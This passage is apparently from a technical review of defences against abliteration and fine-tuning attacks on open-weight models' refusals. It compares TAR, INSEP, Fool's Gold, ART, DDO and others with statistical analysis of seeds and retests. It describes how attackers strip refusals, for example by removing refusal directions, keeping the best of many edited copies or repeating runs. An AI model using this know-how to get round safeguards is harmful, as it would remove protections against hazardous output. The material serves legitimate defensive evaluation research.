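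How large the margin should be depends on what the developer gets in return, so it can't be determined statistically. Tamirisa and colleagues show this trade-off for TAR's biosecurity safeguard by varying how strongly training emphasised resistance to attack. The undefended model scored 67.3 percent on the MMLU subjects they wanted to preserve.

| Emphasis on resistance | Accuracy on preserved subjects, before attack | Biosecurity accuracy, average after attacks |
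|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 62.5% | 39.9% |
| Stronger | 54.7% | 35.2% |

The stronger setting lowered the general knowledge score by another 7.8 points and the attacker's average score by 4.7 points. The researchers chose it for their final model. A developer hoping to attract users might well have chosen the weaker setting, and no single limit on acceptable loss of general knowledge would suit both.

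### Why MMLU alone misleads

MMLU takes little compute and its scores are easy to compare across papers, and several earlier studies of abliteration defences used little else to measure quality. But MMLU only requires a model to choose one of four options, so a model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph may still choose correctly.

An example is the version of INSEP, mentioned earlier, that Brugere and colleagues trained without the term that preserves helpful answers (the compliance term). Its results on Qwen2.5-7B were:

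| Measure | Full INSEP | Without the compliance term |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm over five attacks | 0.056 | 0.031 |
| MMLU | 0.782 | 0.681 |
| Coherence | 1.000 | 0.587 |
| Directness | 0.995 | 0.577 |
| Harmless prompts not refused | 0.933 | 0.708 |

The model keeps 87 percent of its MMLU score, a loss that a developer might accept in exchange for lower harm. The coherence score shows that about four in ten replies were broken. These are averages over three training runs that differed greatly, so the damage was probably much worse in some runs than in others.

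MMLU can also fail to distinguish a working model from a damaged one. On Mistral-7B, RR and INSEP both scored 0.609, compared with 0.642 for the original model, even though RR's replies were often incoherent and 99.7 percent of INSEP's were coherent. On OLMo-2-13B, RR and Booster both scored 0.656, but only 67.3 percent of RR's replies were coherent, compared with 99.4 percent of Booster's.

A tester with little time would learn more from adding a few hundred ordinary requests that need written answers than from another multiple-choice benchmark.

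### Divergence as a shortcut

Some developers measure how far a changed model's predictions have moved from the original's. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two such sets of probabilities:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

P(x) is the probability the original model gives token x, Q(x) is the probability the changed model gives it, and the sum covers all tokens. The result is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge. Computing it requires no judge or reference answers, so developers can do it repeatedly during training.

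The version that needs the least compute measures divergence only at the first token of each answer. Young found that models with a small first-token divergence could still lose a lot of capability. Across 56 modified models, the rank correlation between first-token divergence and change in capability was −0.03, which is practically zero. Two models can begin an answer the same way and then differ in the calculation or the facts that follow. Divergence measured over whole answers had a stronger correlation of −0.48, meaning that models whose predictions had moved further tended to lose more capability.

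The choice of test prompts also affects the result. Fool's Gold includes a training term that penalises divergence from the original model on a set of benign texts. In the marker experiment, divergence was about 0.002 on benign texts of this kind, but between 0.020 and 0.054 at the start of answers to benign prompts the model had not seen. A developer who checked only texts of the first kind would have underestimated the change by a factor of at least eight. Russinovich cautions that these figures don't guarantee that the model is as useful as before.

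Divergence can't show that ability is preserved, because it gives the same weight to a harmless change of wording as to an equally probable change from a right number to a wrong one. It is still useful for spotting a training run that has gone badly wrong.

### Harmless fine-tuning after the defence

Some people download open weights to train the model further on their own material, such as a company's documents or texts from a specialist field. A defence that blocks all further training would remove much of the value of publishing the weights, even if the released model scored perfectly on every benchmark.

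Tamirisa and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two TAR-defended models on economics texts. They measured accuracy on MMLU's economics questions and on the WMDP questions that each safeguard was meant to block.

| Safeguard | Economics, before → after | WMDP, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 59.7% → 64.7% | 28.1% → 30.1% |
| Chemical security | 58.6% → 62.8% | 28.4% → 27.5% |

Both models learned some economics, and their scores on hazardous knowledge stayed near the level of guessing. This is good evidence that TAR doesn't block all further training, but the original model wasn't given the same fine-tuning for comparison, so we can't tell whether the defended models learn as well. If the original would have gained 10 points, the defence would have halved the benefit users get from fine-tuning.

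Economics is also an easy case because it has little to do with biology or chemistry. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that users must keep material resembling the blocked knowledge out of their training data, or the fine-tuned model may perform poorly. An economist can easily do that, but a hospital laboratory or a vaccine developer may not be able to. A fair test should therefore include fine-tuning on legitimate material that resembles the blocked knowledge.

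In the harmless fine-tuning described earlier, Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B on the training portion of BioProBench only after the attack. Accuracy on BioProBench's test questions fell from 41.0 to 34.6 percent after 300 steps and was 35.9 percent after 3,000. Hedged answers became confident wrong ones. These results apply to someone who has already stripped the model's defences, not to an ordinary user who fine-tunes the released version.

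Fool's Gold in particular needs to be tested after innocent fine-tuning. The defence ties false answers to the state a model reaches when it loses its refusals, and such fine-tuning sometimes weakens refusals. A company that trained it on its own protocols could, in principle, trigger some of the false answers without attacking the model. Russinovich doesn't measure whether this happens.

A tester could fine-tune the original model and the unattacked defended model on the same harmless data, compare how much each one learns, and then repeat the refusal, over-refusal and protocol tests on both. If only the defended model started giving more wrong values, the defence would have made ordinary customisation unsafe, even though the model passed every check at release.

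## Repeating the test across models, training runs and attack runs

A fatal-flaw rate or harm score comes from one set of prompts, a few sampled answers to each, one trained copy of the defence, one attack run and one base model (the original model that the developer defends). Changing any of these could change the score. The claim being tested determines which of them a tester has to vary when repeating the test.

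| Source of variation | What to repeat | Claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | Several answers to each prompt | How often an attacker who asks once gets a usable answer |
| Prompts | More held-out prompts | This attacked model behaves this way on requests of this kind |
| Attack run | The whole attack, from new seeds | This model resists this attack |
| Defence training | Training, from new seeds | The method works on this base model |
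| Base model | The whole test, on unrelated models | The method works on open-weight models in general |

A developer about to publish one finished model doesn't need to retrain it for the test, because attackers will get only that copy. Anyone recommending the method to other developers needs to test it on retrained models, because those developers will each train a new copy.

### Prompts and sampled answers

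On Qwen3-14B, Russinovich sampled four answers to each of 74 validation prompts, or 296 answers. These are not 296 independent observations, because a prompt that draws one flawed answer is likely to draw another. If N prompts have k answers each, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, the sample is worth about this many independent answers:

Nk ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Suppose, for illustration, that ρ is 0.6:

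296 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.6) ≈ 106

For a measured rate of 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is then ±9.5 percentage points, compared with ±5.7 for 296 independent answers. Sampling 16 answers to each prompt would raise the effective sample size only from 106 to 118, whereas using four times as many prompts would raise it to 423.

The real correlation on Qwen3-14B seems to be lower. The published interval for its fatal-flaw rate, 0.845 to 0.943, is about as wide as 145 independent answers would give, which implies a ρ of about 0.35. The interval for gpt-oss-20b, 0.583 to 0.857, is wider than 74 prompts could produce even if all four answers to every prompt agreed, so that result must come from fewer prompts than the 74 to 94 that Russinovich reports for his validation splits.

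### Intervals and paired tests

When each observation is independent, as when a model gives one answer to each prompt, a tester can use the Wilson interval. For a measured proportion p from n observations, its ends are:

(p + z²÷2n ± z√(p(1 − p)÷n + z²÷4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²÷n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. It behaves sensibly near 0 and 1, where the usual textbook formula fails. If a model refuses none of 24 prompts, the textbook interval has no width at all, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 14 percent.

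Young compares two models on the same prompts using McNemar's test, which ignores the prompts that both models refuse or both answer. If the models are equally likely to refuse, the remaining prompts should split roughly evenly between them. After one attack on the two Gemma models, 206 prompts were refused only by the older model and 160 only by the newer one. The difference of 4.7 points was not significant after adjustment for the 23 tests in the study (p = 0.093). After another attack on the two Mistral models, the split was 22 to 56. This difference was smaller, at 3.5 points, but significant (p = 0.001) because the models disagreed on far fewer prompts and the split was more lopsided.

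When a model gives several answers to each prompt, a tester can use a prompt-level bootstrap. A program randomly draws prompts from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, keeping all the answers to a prompt together, and then recalculates the rate. Russinovich repeats this 10,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95 percent of the results. For the difference between the defended and undefended models, the program calculates both rates from the same redrawn prompts each time.

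All three methods measure only the uncertainty that comes from prompts and answers, so the intervals would be just as narrow even if retraining the defence produced a completely different model.

### Three training runs, three attack runs

Brugere and colleagues trained each defence three times on each base model. They attacked every trained copy with the same three attack seeds, which change the sample of prompts used to estimate the refusal direction. This crossed design makes it possible to separate variation between copies from variation between attacks. Three of the weight edits produced nine harm scores each, and the automated search and the forced opening words produced three each, for a total of 33 scores for each defence on each base model.

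The nine scores for an edit come from only three trained copies, so they are clustered in the same way as four answers to one prompt. The researchers therefore calculate one composite score per copy and report the mean of the three composite scores with its standard error.

For AMRA, the defence that hides the refusal signal behind random aliases, the mean composite on Qwen2.5-7B was 0.416 and the standard error 0.197. The standard deviation across the three copies is therefore:

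0.197 × √3 ≈ 0.34

Given that mean and standard deviation, the best of the three copies must have scored between 0.61 and 0.81, and the worst between 0.02 and 0.22. On the same model, the second-ranked defence averaged 0.607 and the last-ranked 0.291. A study with a single training run could therefore have ranked AMRA second or last, depending on the seed.

AMRA was much steadier on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-14B, with a standard error of 0.019 on each, but unstable again on OLMo-2-13B, at 0.171. The standard error for latent adversarial training (LAT) was 0.184 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.010 on Mistral-7B. A tester therefore can't assume that training variation measured on one base model applies to another.

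Three runs are enough to show that a defence is unstable, but too few to measure its average well. With three runs, a 95 percent confidence interval extends 4.30 standard errors either side of the average, compared with 1.96 for a large sample. For INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B that is about 0.07 either way, too little to erase its lead. For AMRA it is 0.85, so the interval covers nearly every possible score.

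Repeating an attack can matter as much. For a study of INSEP's components, the researchers measured INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B again, with newly trained copies. Four of the five harm scores were within 0.003 of their first values. The score under the automated search, which ran only once per copy, fell from 0.171 to 0.076. That score had been INSEP's worst-case harm on this model, so the second set of runs would have cut the worst-case figure by more than half.

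Few earlier studies could have detected such differences. Of the eight defence papers that Brugere and colleagues catalogue, six repeated no runs with a new seed, one repeated a single attack, and one repeated the training.

### Older and newer releases

Young's comparison of older and newer models shows how variation between attack runs can look like a difference between models. The developer of a recent optimisation-based edit had reported that edits based on refusal directions increasingly fail on the latest models. If so, the safety defences of newer models would be getting harder to remove, at least with these older methods.

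Young tested an older and a newer model from each of four families, all with 22 to 32 billion parameters, and a pair of smaller Qwen models. The newer model in each pair came out 9 to 23 months after the older one. Young attacked every model with three edits that remove refusal directions (four for the small pair) and with the optimisation-based edit, which doesn't estimate a direction. Every attack had the same nominal search budget and the same limit on how much it could change the model's output.

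Each edited model then answered each of 972 held-out harmful prompts once. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points.

| Pair | Before any attack | After direction-based edits (average) | After the optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
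| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Young had predicted that the newer model would keep more refusal under every attack. None of the four larger pairs fits that prediction. The changes range from −1 to +37 points under the direction-based edits and from −26 to +34 under the optimisation-based one. For Gemma and OLMo, the changes have opposite signs under the two kinds of edit.

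Some newer models also refused more to begin with, but Young's retention measure, described earlier, accounts for this. After direction-based edits, retention was 43.4 points higher for the newer OLMo model than for the older one. In the other three large pairs, the differences ranged from −6.6 to +6.0 points, and none was distinguishable from zero.

### How much one attack differs from the next

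Young repeated the attacks on the small pair with a second seed. The refusal rate left after an attack changed significantly in all ten combinations of model and attack, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. After the first run of the optimisation-based edit, the newer model refused 14.2 points more often than the older one (McNemar p < 0.001). After the second run, the difference was 0.0 points.

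The first p-value correctly showed that the two edited models from that run differed by more than the choice of prompts could explain, but the test included no data on how results vary from run to run.

Young estimated the missing variation from the repeated attacks:

σ = √(Σdᵢ² ÷ 2n)

Here dᵢ is the difference in remaining refusal between the two runs of combination i, and n is the number of combinations, ten. The sum is divided by 2n because each difference contains the random error of two runs. The result, σ = 9.2 points, is the typical variation of a single attack run. A comparison between two models uses two such runs, so its standard deviation is σ√2, or 12.9 points. Young flagged a difference as larger than the noise only if it exceeded twice that, 25.9 points. Five of the 16 differences for individual attacks on the four larger pairs exceeded this threshold.

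Averaging over three direction-based edits reduces the noise to σ√(2 ÷ 3), about 7.5 points. The OLMo increase of 36.9 points then has a 95 percent interval from 22.1 to 51.7, including the small uncertainty from prompts.

σ may not be constant, because a refusal rate near 0 or 100 percent can vary less than one near 50 percent. Young therefore also tried σ = 0.83 × p(1 − p), where p is the refusal rate. This gives about 21 points at a refusal rate of 50 percent and 3 points at 4 percent. The constant and varying σ fitted the ten repeated attacks about equally well.

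The OLMo increase is the only unadjusted difference that stands out under both. Even that result depends on the estimate of σ, which could plausibly be as low as 6.4 or as high as 16.1 points. At the upper limit of the second version, the increase no longer stands out. Young also had to assume that models with 4 and 7 billion parameters vary as much between attack runs as models several times their size.

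The OLMo result is also specific to the attack. The newer model resisted one class of edit better, but it refused only 10.8 percent of prompts after the optimisation-based edit, and a stripped version that someone else had published refused only 0.7 percent.

Variation between runs helps the attacker, who can repeat an attack and keep the best result. If σ is 9.2 points and the results follow a bell curve, the best of five runs leaves on average about 11 points less refusal than a typical run. The earlier advice to look at worst-case harm as well as the mean therefore applies to repeated runs too. The computing time is manageable, since the 31 searches Young timed in the main study took about 18 hours in total on one processor.

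### Why the pair is the unit

Young's question was about newer releases in general, and the four larger pairs provide only four observations on it. Using 972 prompts makes each observation more precise but doesn't increase their number. When each pair counts as one observation, direction-based edits left an average of 12.8 points more refusal on the newer models than on the older ones, with an interval from −13.9 to +39.5. The data are compatible with newer models being much harder to strip of refusal, or somewhat easier.

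Treating prompts as the unit of analysis can give false confidence. Young also tested whether the change between releases depends on the class of edit. A pooled test that treated the prompts as independent found that it does (p < 0.001). With the pair as the unit, the optimisation-based change averaged 11.5 points below the direction-based one, but the interval ran from −57.6 to +34.6, which includes zero.

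The choice also affects how different the pairs seem. I² estimates the share of the variation between results that random error can't explain. If prompts are treated as the only source of error, I² is 99 to 100 percent, so the differences between pairs seem almost entirely real. Including variation between attack runs lowers I² for the direction-based edits to 80 percent with a constant σ, 46 percent with the σ that depends on the refusal rate, and 20 percent when refusal is measured in log-odds. Four pairs are too few to show which of these estimates is closest to the truth.

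These comparisons also can't isolate the effect of newer safety training, because the models in each pair differ in size, architecture and other training too. In the small pair, the newer model is the smaller one. A tester would have concluded from OLMo alone that new releases resist direction-based edits, and from Mistral Small alone that they don't.

Young recommends that an audit use at least one attack of each class and at least two seeds for each model and attack. Young's main study ran each attack only once, so it doesn't meet the recommendation on seeds.

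### Eight models defended with Fool's Gold

The same reasoning applies to a defence. For a claim that Fool's Gold works on open-weight models in general, the sample size is the number of base models tested. Russinovich tested eight, from five families by his count.

| Model | Fatal-flaw rate after attack (95% interval) | Added by the defence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.202 (0.149–0.258) | 0.066 (0.008–0.125) |
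| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.508 (0.436–0.577) | 0.378 (0.314–0.441) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.654 (0.585–0.718) | 0.585 (0.516–0.652) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.511 (0.441–0.574) | 0.412 (0.346–0.479) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.899 (0.845–0.943) | 0.713 (0.642–0.780) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.726 (0.583–0.857) | 0.274 (0.119–0.429) |
| gemma-4-31B | 0.857 (0.768–0.938) | 0.839 (0.750–0.920) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.617 (0.553–0.681) | 0.553 (0.489–0.617) |

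Seven models pass the 0.40 mark, with rates from 0.508 to 0.899, and Qwen3.5-9B fails. None of the intervals contains 0.40, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to have determined whether any model passed or failed.

The eight models are not a random sample of open-weight models. Russinovich selected them, and each had to pass a screen showing that an attack on the original produced harmful content. If they were a random sample, the Wilson interval for the share of models on which the defence passes would run from 0.53 to 0.98. Selection may have shifted that interval in either direction. Five of the eight are also Qwen models, four of them from one line, and related models may succeed or fail together. If they do, the eight provide less evidence than eight independent tests would, and the interval is too narrow.

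The table also leaves out variation between training runs. Russinovich repeated training from different seeds for the harmless marker, but he doesn't report doing so for the full defence. Some of the differences between models may therefore be due to chance in training. Results for INSEP's rivals show that this effect can be large, but those methods work differently, so their figures can't be applied here.

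The fatal-flaw rate rises with size across the three Qwen3.5 models, from 0.202 to 0.508 to 0.654. The models also differed in how much training they received and in the attack used, so the rise doesn't establish that the defence works better on larger models, and Russinovich warns against reading it as a scaling law. The 9B model had completed only the first stage of training, at which fatal-flaw rates were typically 0.2 to 0.4. The largest model uses only about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters for each token, and when the models are ordered by parameters used per token, the rates are 0.202, 0.654 and 0.508. Qwen3-14B, the second smallest of the eight models by total size, has the highest rate.

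A fair test of the effect of model size would give every model in a family the same amount of training and the same attack, and would train each model several times.

Qwen3.8-27B, which came out after Russinovich had fixed the recipe, had a rate of 0.511, almost the same as the 0.508 of its same-sized predecessor, Qwen3.5-27B. The defence's own contribution was also similar. This agreement suggests that the result on this line of models doesn't depend on one lucky training run. However, Russinovich added Qwen3.8-27B too late for the expert audit to cover it.

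The result counts as one success in one attempt when used as evidence about future models, so the Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 0.21 to 1. Raising the lower bound to 0.80 would take 16 successes in a row on unrelated models, all chosen after the recipe was fixed.

### What outsiders would need

Russinovich publishes his code and numerical verdicts but withholds the answers and the models, and he shares the full judging instructions only with vetted researchers. Another team can therefore recalculate his rates, but it can't check the judge's labels or repeat the attacks on the models he trained.

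Withholding the defended weights does little to stop attackers who want hazardous answers, because the originals of all eight models are public. The stronger reason to withhold them is that, as mentioned earlier, innocent users of stripped copies would get confident false answers. Giving the weights to an independent evaluator, who would attack them on closed machines and publish only the scores, would largely avoid that problem.

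A team without the withheld material could still start again from a public model, using the published training code and its own prompts and false answers. Russinovich gives a training time of about 30 hours for gemma-4-31B. A successful replication would be stronger evidence than a rerun with the original files, because the two tests would share little except the method, but a failure would be harder to interpret, because the new prompts or false answers could have caused it. The team would also have to generate and store hazardous text, which restricts the work to laboratories that can do so securely.

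INSEP is easier to rebuild because its training uses public benchmarks and requires no false hazardous answers. Brugere and colleagues publish their settings but not their extended prompt pool. They had the same difficulty with three of the six rival defences, which they had to recreate from written descriptions because no code was public.

Young released most of the stripped models from the release comparison, along with the logs and the label for every response, but not the text of the responses. Written settings alone may not be enough to reproduce a model. When Young rebuilt models made with the optimisation-based edit on a different type of processor, the number of refusals on the 100 development prompts changed by 5 to 9, compared with at most 2 on the original machine.

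The discrepancy was larger when Young tried to reproduce someone else's result. The publisher of a stripped Qwen3.8-27B, made with the same edit at its default settings, had reported no refusals on 100 prompts, but Young's two attempts left 59 and 63 refusals. A public model made in the same way refused 26.4 percent of the held-out prompts, while Young's own version refused 40.4 percent. Young could make that comparison only because the public model's weights were available, and the cause of the gap is still unknown.

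## What happened when published defences were tested again

Developers usually test a defence first against the attack they designed it to resist. When other researchers tried different attacks, the defences often performed much worse, though several of these later tests have weaknesses too.

### Tamper-resistant training

TAR was an early attempt to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues first give the model an ordinary safeguard. They then simulate fine-tuning attacks during training and adjust the weights so that the attacked copy still does badly on hazardous material. A separate training term preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

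An early design trained the model to increase the simulated attacker's loss. The attack failed for its first few steps but quickly recovered. Training the attacked copy to make uncertain predictions eventually blocked the attack for its whole length. A tester who ran only the first few steps of the attack would have missed the difference between the two designs.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, which differed in data, learning rate, batch size and training algorithm. They included some because those attacks had broken earlier versions of the defence. This testing was more thorough than most first evaluations, but all 26 attacks used fine-tuning.

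Later tests were less favourable, even against fine-tuning attacks. According to Kuo and colleagues, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) and an MIT thesis by Sarah Zhang both found TAR brittle to simple variations of the attack. Testing against 26 versions of one kind of attack can therefore still miss a version that works. In TamperBench, described earlier, TAR lowered worst-case harm by only 0.12, on a model that had lost much of its general knowledge.

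### Fine-tuning defences against a weight edit

In the widest comparison from their study of attacks without fine-tuning, Kuo and colleagues tested five defences built against fine-tuning: TAR, SEAM, RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster. SEAM is designed so that training the model on harmful material also damages its general ability. RepNoise makes the model's internal representations of harmful text look random, and Vaccine makes its representations less sensitive to disturbance.

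The table gives attack success rates for all of these except Booster on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using prompts from BeaverTails. The last three rows include ART, the defence that Kuo and colleagues propose.

| Version | Fine-tuning | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.6% | 99% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
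| SEAM with ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67% |

The four older defences in the table still let the weight edit succeed on 79 to 98 percent of prompts. RepNoise and SEAM also did little against fine-tuning, the attack they were designed to resist.

These figures depend partly on how the testers counted success. In their main experiments, Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited copies of each 8-billion-parameter model and counted a prompt as a success if any copy gave a harmful answer. They also tested with fewer copies, which they chose using validation prompts.

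| Defence and prompts | One copy | Ten copies | All 96 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, BeaverTails | 58% | 70% | 73% |
| SEAM, AdvBench | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| SEAM, HarmBench | 8% | 93% | 93% |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 6% | 15% | 26% |
| TAR, AdvBench | 30% | 52% | 68% |
| TAR, HarmBench | 40% | 61% | 77% |

SEAM clearly fails against an attacker who keeps ten copies, which is easy to do in private. The result for TAR is less clear. With one copy, the TAR model complied with 6 percent of BeaverTails prompts, barely above the 5 percent without an attack. On HarmBench, it complied with 29 percent of prompts before any attack.

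The choice of judge may matter even more. The attack success rate against TAR on BeaverTails was 26 percent in the main experiments but 83 percent in the wider comparison, where Kuo and colleagues used a different judge. The rate for the undefended model rose only from 85 to 99 percent. Kuo and colleagues don't separate the judge's effect from other differences between the two tests. Their HarmBench figures for TAR also conflict. The main results give 33 percent, but the table above gives 77 percent for what they describe as the same search.

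Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR and SEAM models to refuse harmful requests. Their TAR results therefore apply to the method, not to the models with restricted biosecurity knowledge that Tamirisa and colleagues built. Some of TAR's resistance may come from lost ability, since the TAR model scored 47.4 percent on MMLU, compared with 68.0 percent for the undefended model.

### ART

During training, ART (abliteration-resistant tuning) finds the layer where a weight edit most increases the likelihood of harmful text. It applies the edit there and updates the weights to make the edited copy less likely to produce harmful text. A separate loss term keeps the unedited model's responses safe.

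On Gemma3-1B, ART reduced the weight edit's success rate from 93 to 49 percent, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0 to 11 percent. On the larger Llama model, the edit still succeeded on 65 percent of prompts, and ART did not protect against fine-tuning. Combining ART with TAR gave the lowest attack success rate for fine-tuning and nearly the lowest for the weight edit.

Kuo and colleagues describe ART as an initial approach that developers can add to other defences. They tested it against the kind of edit used in its training and against forced opening words. They didn't test it against automated searches or edits that remove several directions, and they didn't repeat the training with new seeds.

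### Longer refusals

Ordinary refusals are short and formulaic, which may be why their internal signal is easy to find and remove. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) tried to spread the signal out by teaching models to give longer refusals that provide a neutral overview of the topic, decline the request and explain why. They trained three small models on 4,289 harmful prompts with these refusals and 5,711 ordinary prompts with normal answers.

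They then measured refusal on 550 harmful questions from CatQA, before and after abliteration.

| Model | Ordinary refusals | Extended refusals | Coherent responses, extended version after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% | 96.2% |

The refusal rate fell by at most 9.1 points with the defence and by 78 to 80 points without it. The judge labelled responses as safe or unsafe, so it may have counted some incoherent replies as refusals, but this can't explain the result. Even if every incoherent reply from Llama-2-7B was miscounted, the model's true refusal rate would still be about 82 percent.

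The attack damaged the defended models' other abilities more than it damaged those of the original models. MMLU scores fell by 4.6 points for the defended Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.7 for the original. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become more entangled with the rest of the model.

The evaluation tested only one attack and didn't compare the defence with any others. It also didn't measure over-refusal, which matters because two of the three models refused more harmful prompts after training than before, and they may refuse more harmless ones too.

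### Refusing without the direction, or disguising it

Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) repeatedly estimates the refusal direction as the model learns. It removes that direction from the activations in about half of the training cases and trains the model to refuse anyway. DeepRefusal (2025) also removes the direction at random during training, so the model must rebuild its refusal by other means.

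ReFAT was first evaluated on three models and DeepRefusal on four, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. According to Brugere and colleagues' catalogue, each defence was tested against several jailbreaks but only one abliteration attack. DeepRefusal's developers repeated one jailbreak with new seeds, and ReFAT's developers did not repeat any tests.

AMRA hides the refusal signal behind random aliases and adjusts later parts of the model to detect them. The developer calculates these changes directly, so AMRA needs no training. The first evaluation covered two models and one abliteration attack. It measured refusal, general knowledge, mathematics and text prediction, but not whether replies were coherent or addressed the question.

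### Decoy directions

DDO produces its decoy signal by repurposing a few neurons that normally contribute little to the model's output. The signal is orthogonal to the refusal direction.

Muhamed and colleagues tested DDO more severely than most developers test their own defences. The table gives the attack success rates they measured on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-looking prompts that the unattacked model answered. RepBend is another defence that reshapes the model's internal representations through training.

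| Version | One estimate | Repeated estimates, highest rate | Automated search | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.1% | not given | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 60% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| RR | 1.1% | 75% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 58% | 1.3% | 98.4% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 65% | 18.0% | 91.6% |

DDO's 1.8 percent figure comes from a version of the defence with one decoy neuron per layer, and its 65 percent figure comes from a version with eight groups of more varied decoys. Varied decoys help against attackers who remove many directions but weaken protection against the simplest attack. In a separate comparison, increasing the number of groups from one to four raised that attack's success rate from 10 to 27 percent. A developer therefore can't promise the best figure from each column for one released model.

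The scoring also differs. The 1.8 percent is an average over three judges, whereas the 65 percent comes from one of them, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. But the gap is far too wide for the scoring difference to explain all of it.

RepBend did better than DDO against both stronger attacks. But DDO is faster, taking about two minutes of computing per run compared with hours for RepBend. It was also more consistent across models when the attack used a single estimate. DDO kept that attack's success rate at or below 8 percent on one model from each of six families, while RepBend left it at 81 percent on Mistral-7B. Muhamed and colleagues report results for the stronger attacks, which used repeated estimates and an automated search, only on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so it is unknown whether DDO is as consistent against them.

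### When two retests disagree

Muhamed et al. and Brugere et al. both retested ReFAT and RR, so their results can be compared on three model families. The table covers attacks that remove a single estimated direction. Because Muhamed et al. report success rates and Brugere et al. report harm scores, only the change from the undefended model is comparable.

| Model | Source | Undefended | ReFAT | RR |
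|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Muhamed and colleagues | 66.5% | 7.4% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Brugere and colleagues | 0.121 | 0.570 | 0.123 |
| Qwen3-8B | Muhamed and colleagues | 90.7% | 8.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Brugere and colleagues | 0.647 | 0.582 | 0.651 |
| Mistral-7B | Muhamed and colleagues | 86.3% | 57.6% | 35.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Brugere and colleagues | 0.720 | 0.588 | 0.010 |

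The two groups largely agree about RR. It gave Gemma 2 almost no protection, Qwen3 little or none, and Mistral much more, although Brugere and colleagues found that it had broken many of the Mistral model's replies. RR's near-perfect result on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was therefore a poor guide to how well it would work on other models.

Two studies of ReFAT reached conflicting results. Muhamed and colleagues found that it gave strong protection on Gemma 2 and Qwen3, whereas Brugere and colleagues found that it made Gemma-2-2B much more harmful after an attack and barely helped Qwen3-14B. The studies used different model sizes and different procedures. Muhamed and colleagues tried three to five settings per defence on each of their models. Brugere and colleagues rebuilt ReFAT from its written description and tested only its published settings, with three training seeds. Their poor result may reflect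 a weak defence, an unsuitable setting or a fault in the reconstruction, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which.

### How INSEP works

INSEP, as mentioned earlier, reduces the separation between harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction. Brugere and colleagues measure it as:

d = (mean of p for harmful prompts − mean of p for harmless prompts)² ÷ (variance of p for harmful prompts + variance of p for harmless prompts)

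Here p is how far a prompt's activations lie along the refusal direction. A large d means the two groups are tight and far apart, and a small d means they overlap.

At each training step, the program draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and selects the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart. It then updates a small set of added weights to reduce d for those prompts, and re-estimates the direction at the next step. Three further terms train the model to keep refusing harmful requests, keep answering harmless ones, and refuse even when its reply is forced to begin agreeably.

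On Llama-3.2-1B, 150 steps reduced the distance between the two groups' means from 2.13 to 0.09 and increased the spread within each group from 0.39 to 1.33. Afterwards, the attacker's estimate contained almost no information about which group a prompt belonged to.

A model defended with INSEP still distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. Another direction, calculated to account for the spread of the activations, separated the two groups almost perfectly. Removing that direction gave a harm score of only 0.036 on the defended model, compared with 0.395 on the original. Brugere and colleagues conclude that this direction tracks what a prompt is about rather than the decision to refuse.

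### The INSEP ranking

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences under the five attacks described earlier. The table shows their composite score for each defence, which is higher when mean harm is low, replies are usable and the model retains its knowledge.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-2-1B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-2-13B | Phi-4 | Qwen3-14B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
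| INSEP | 0.833 | 0.837 | 0.850 | 0.629 | 0.865 | 0.814 | 0.734 | 0.831 | 0.799 |
| RR | 0.766 | 0.512 | 0.648 | 0.583 | 0.459 | 0.539 | 0.669 | 0.326 | 0.563 |
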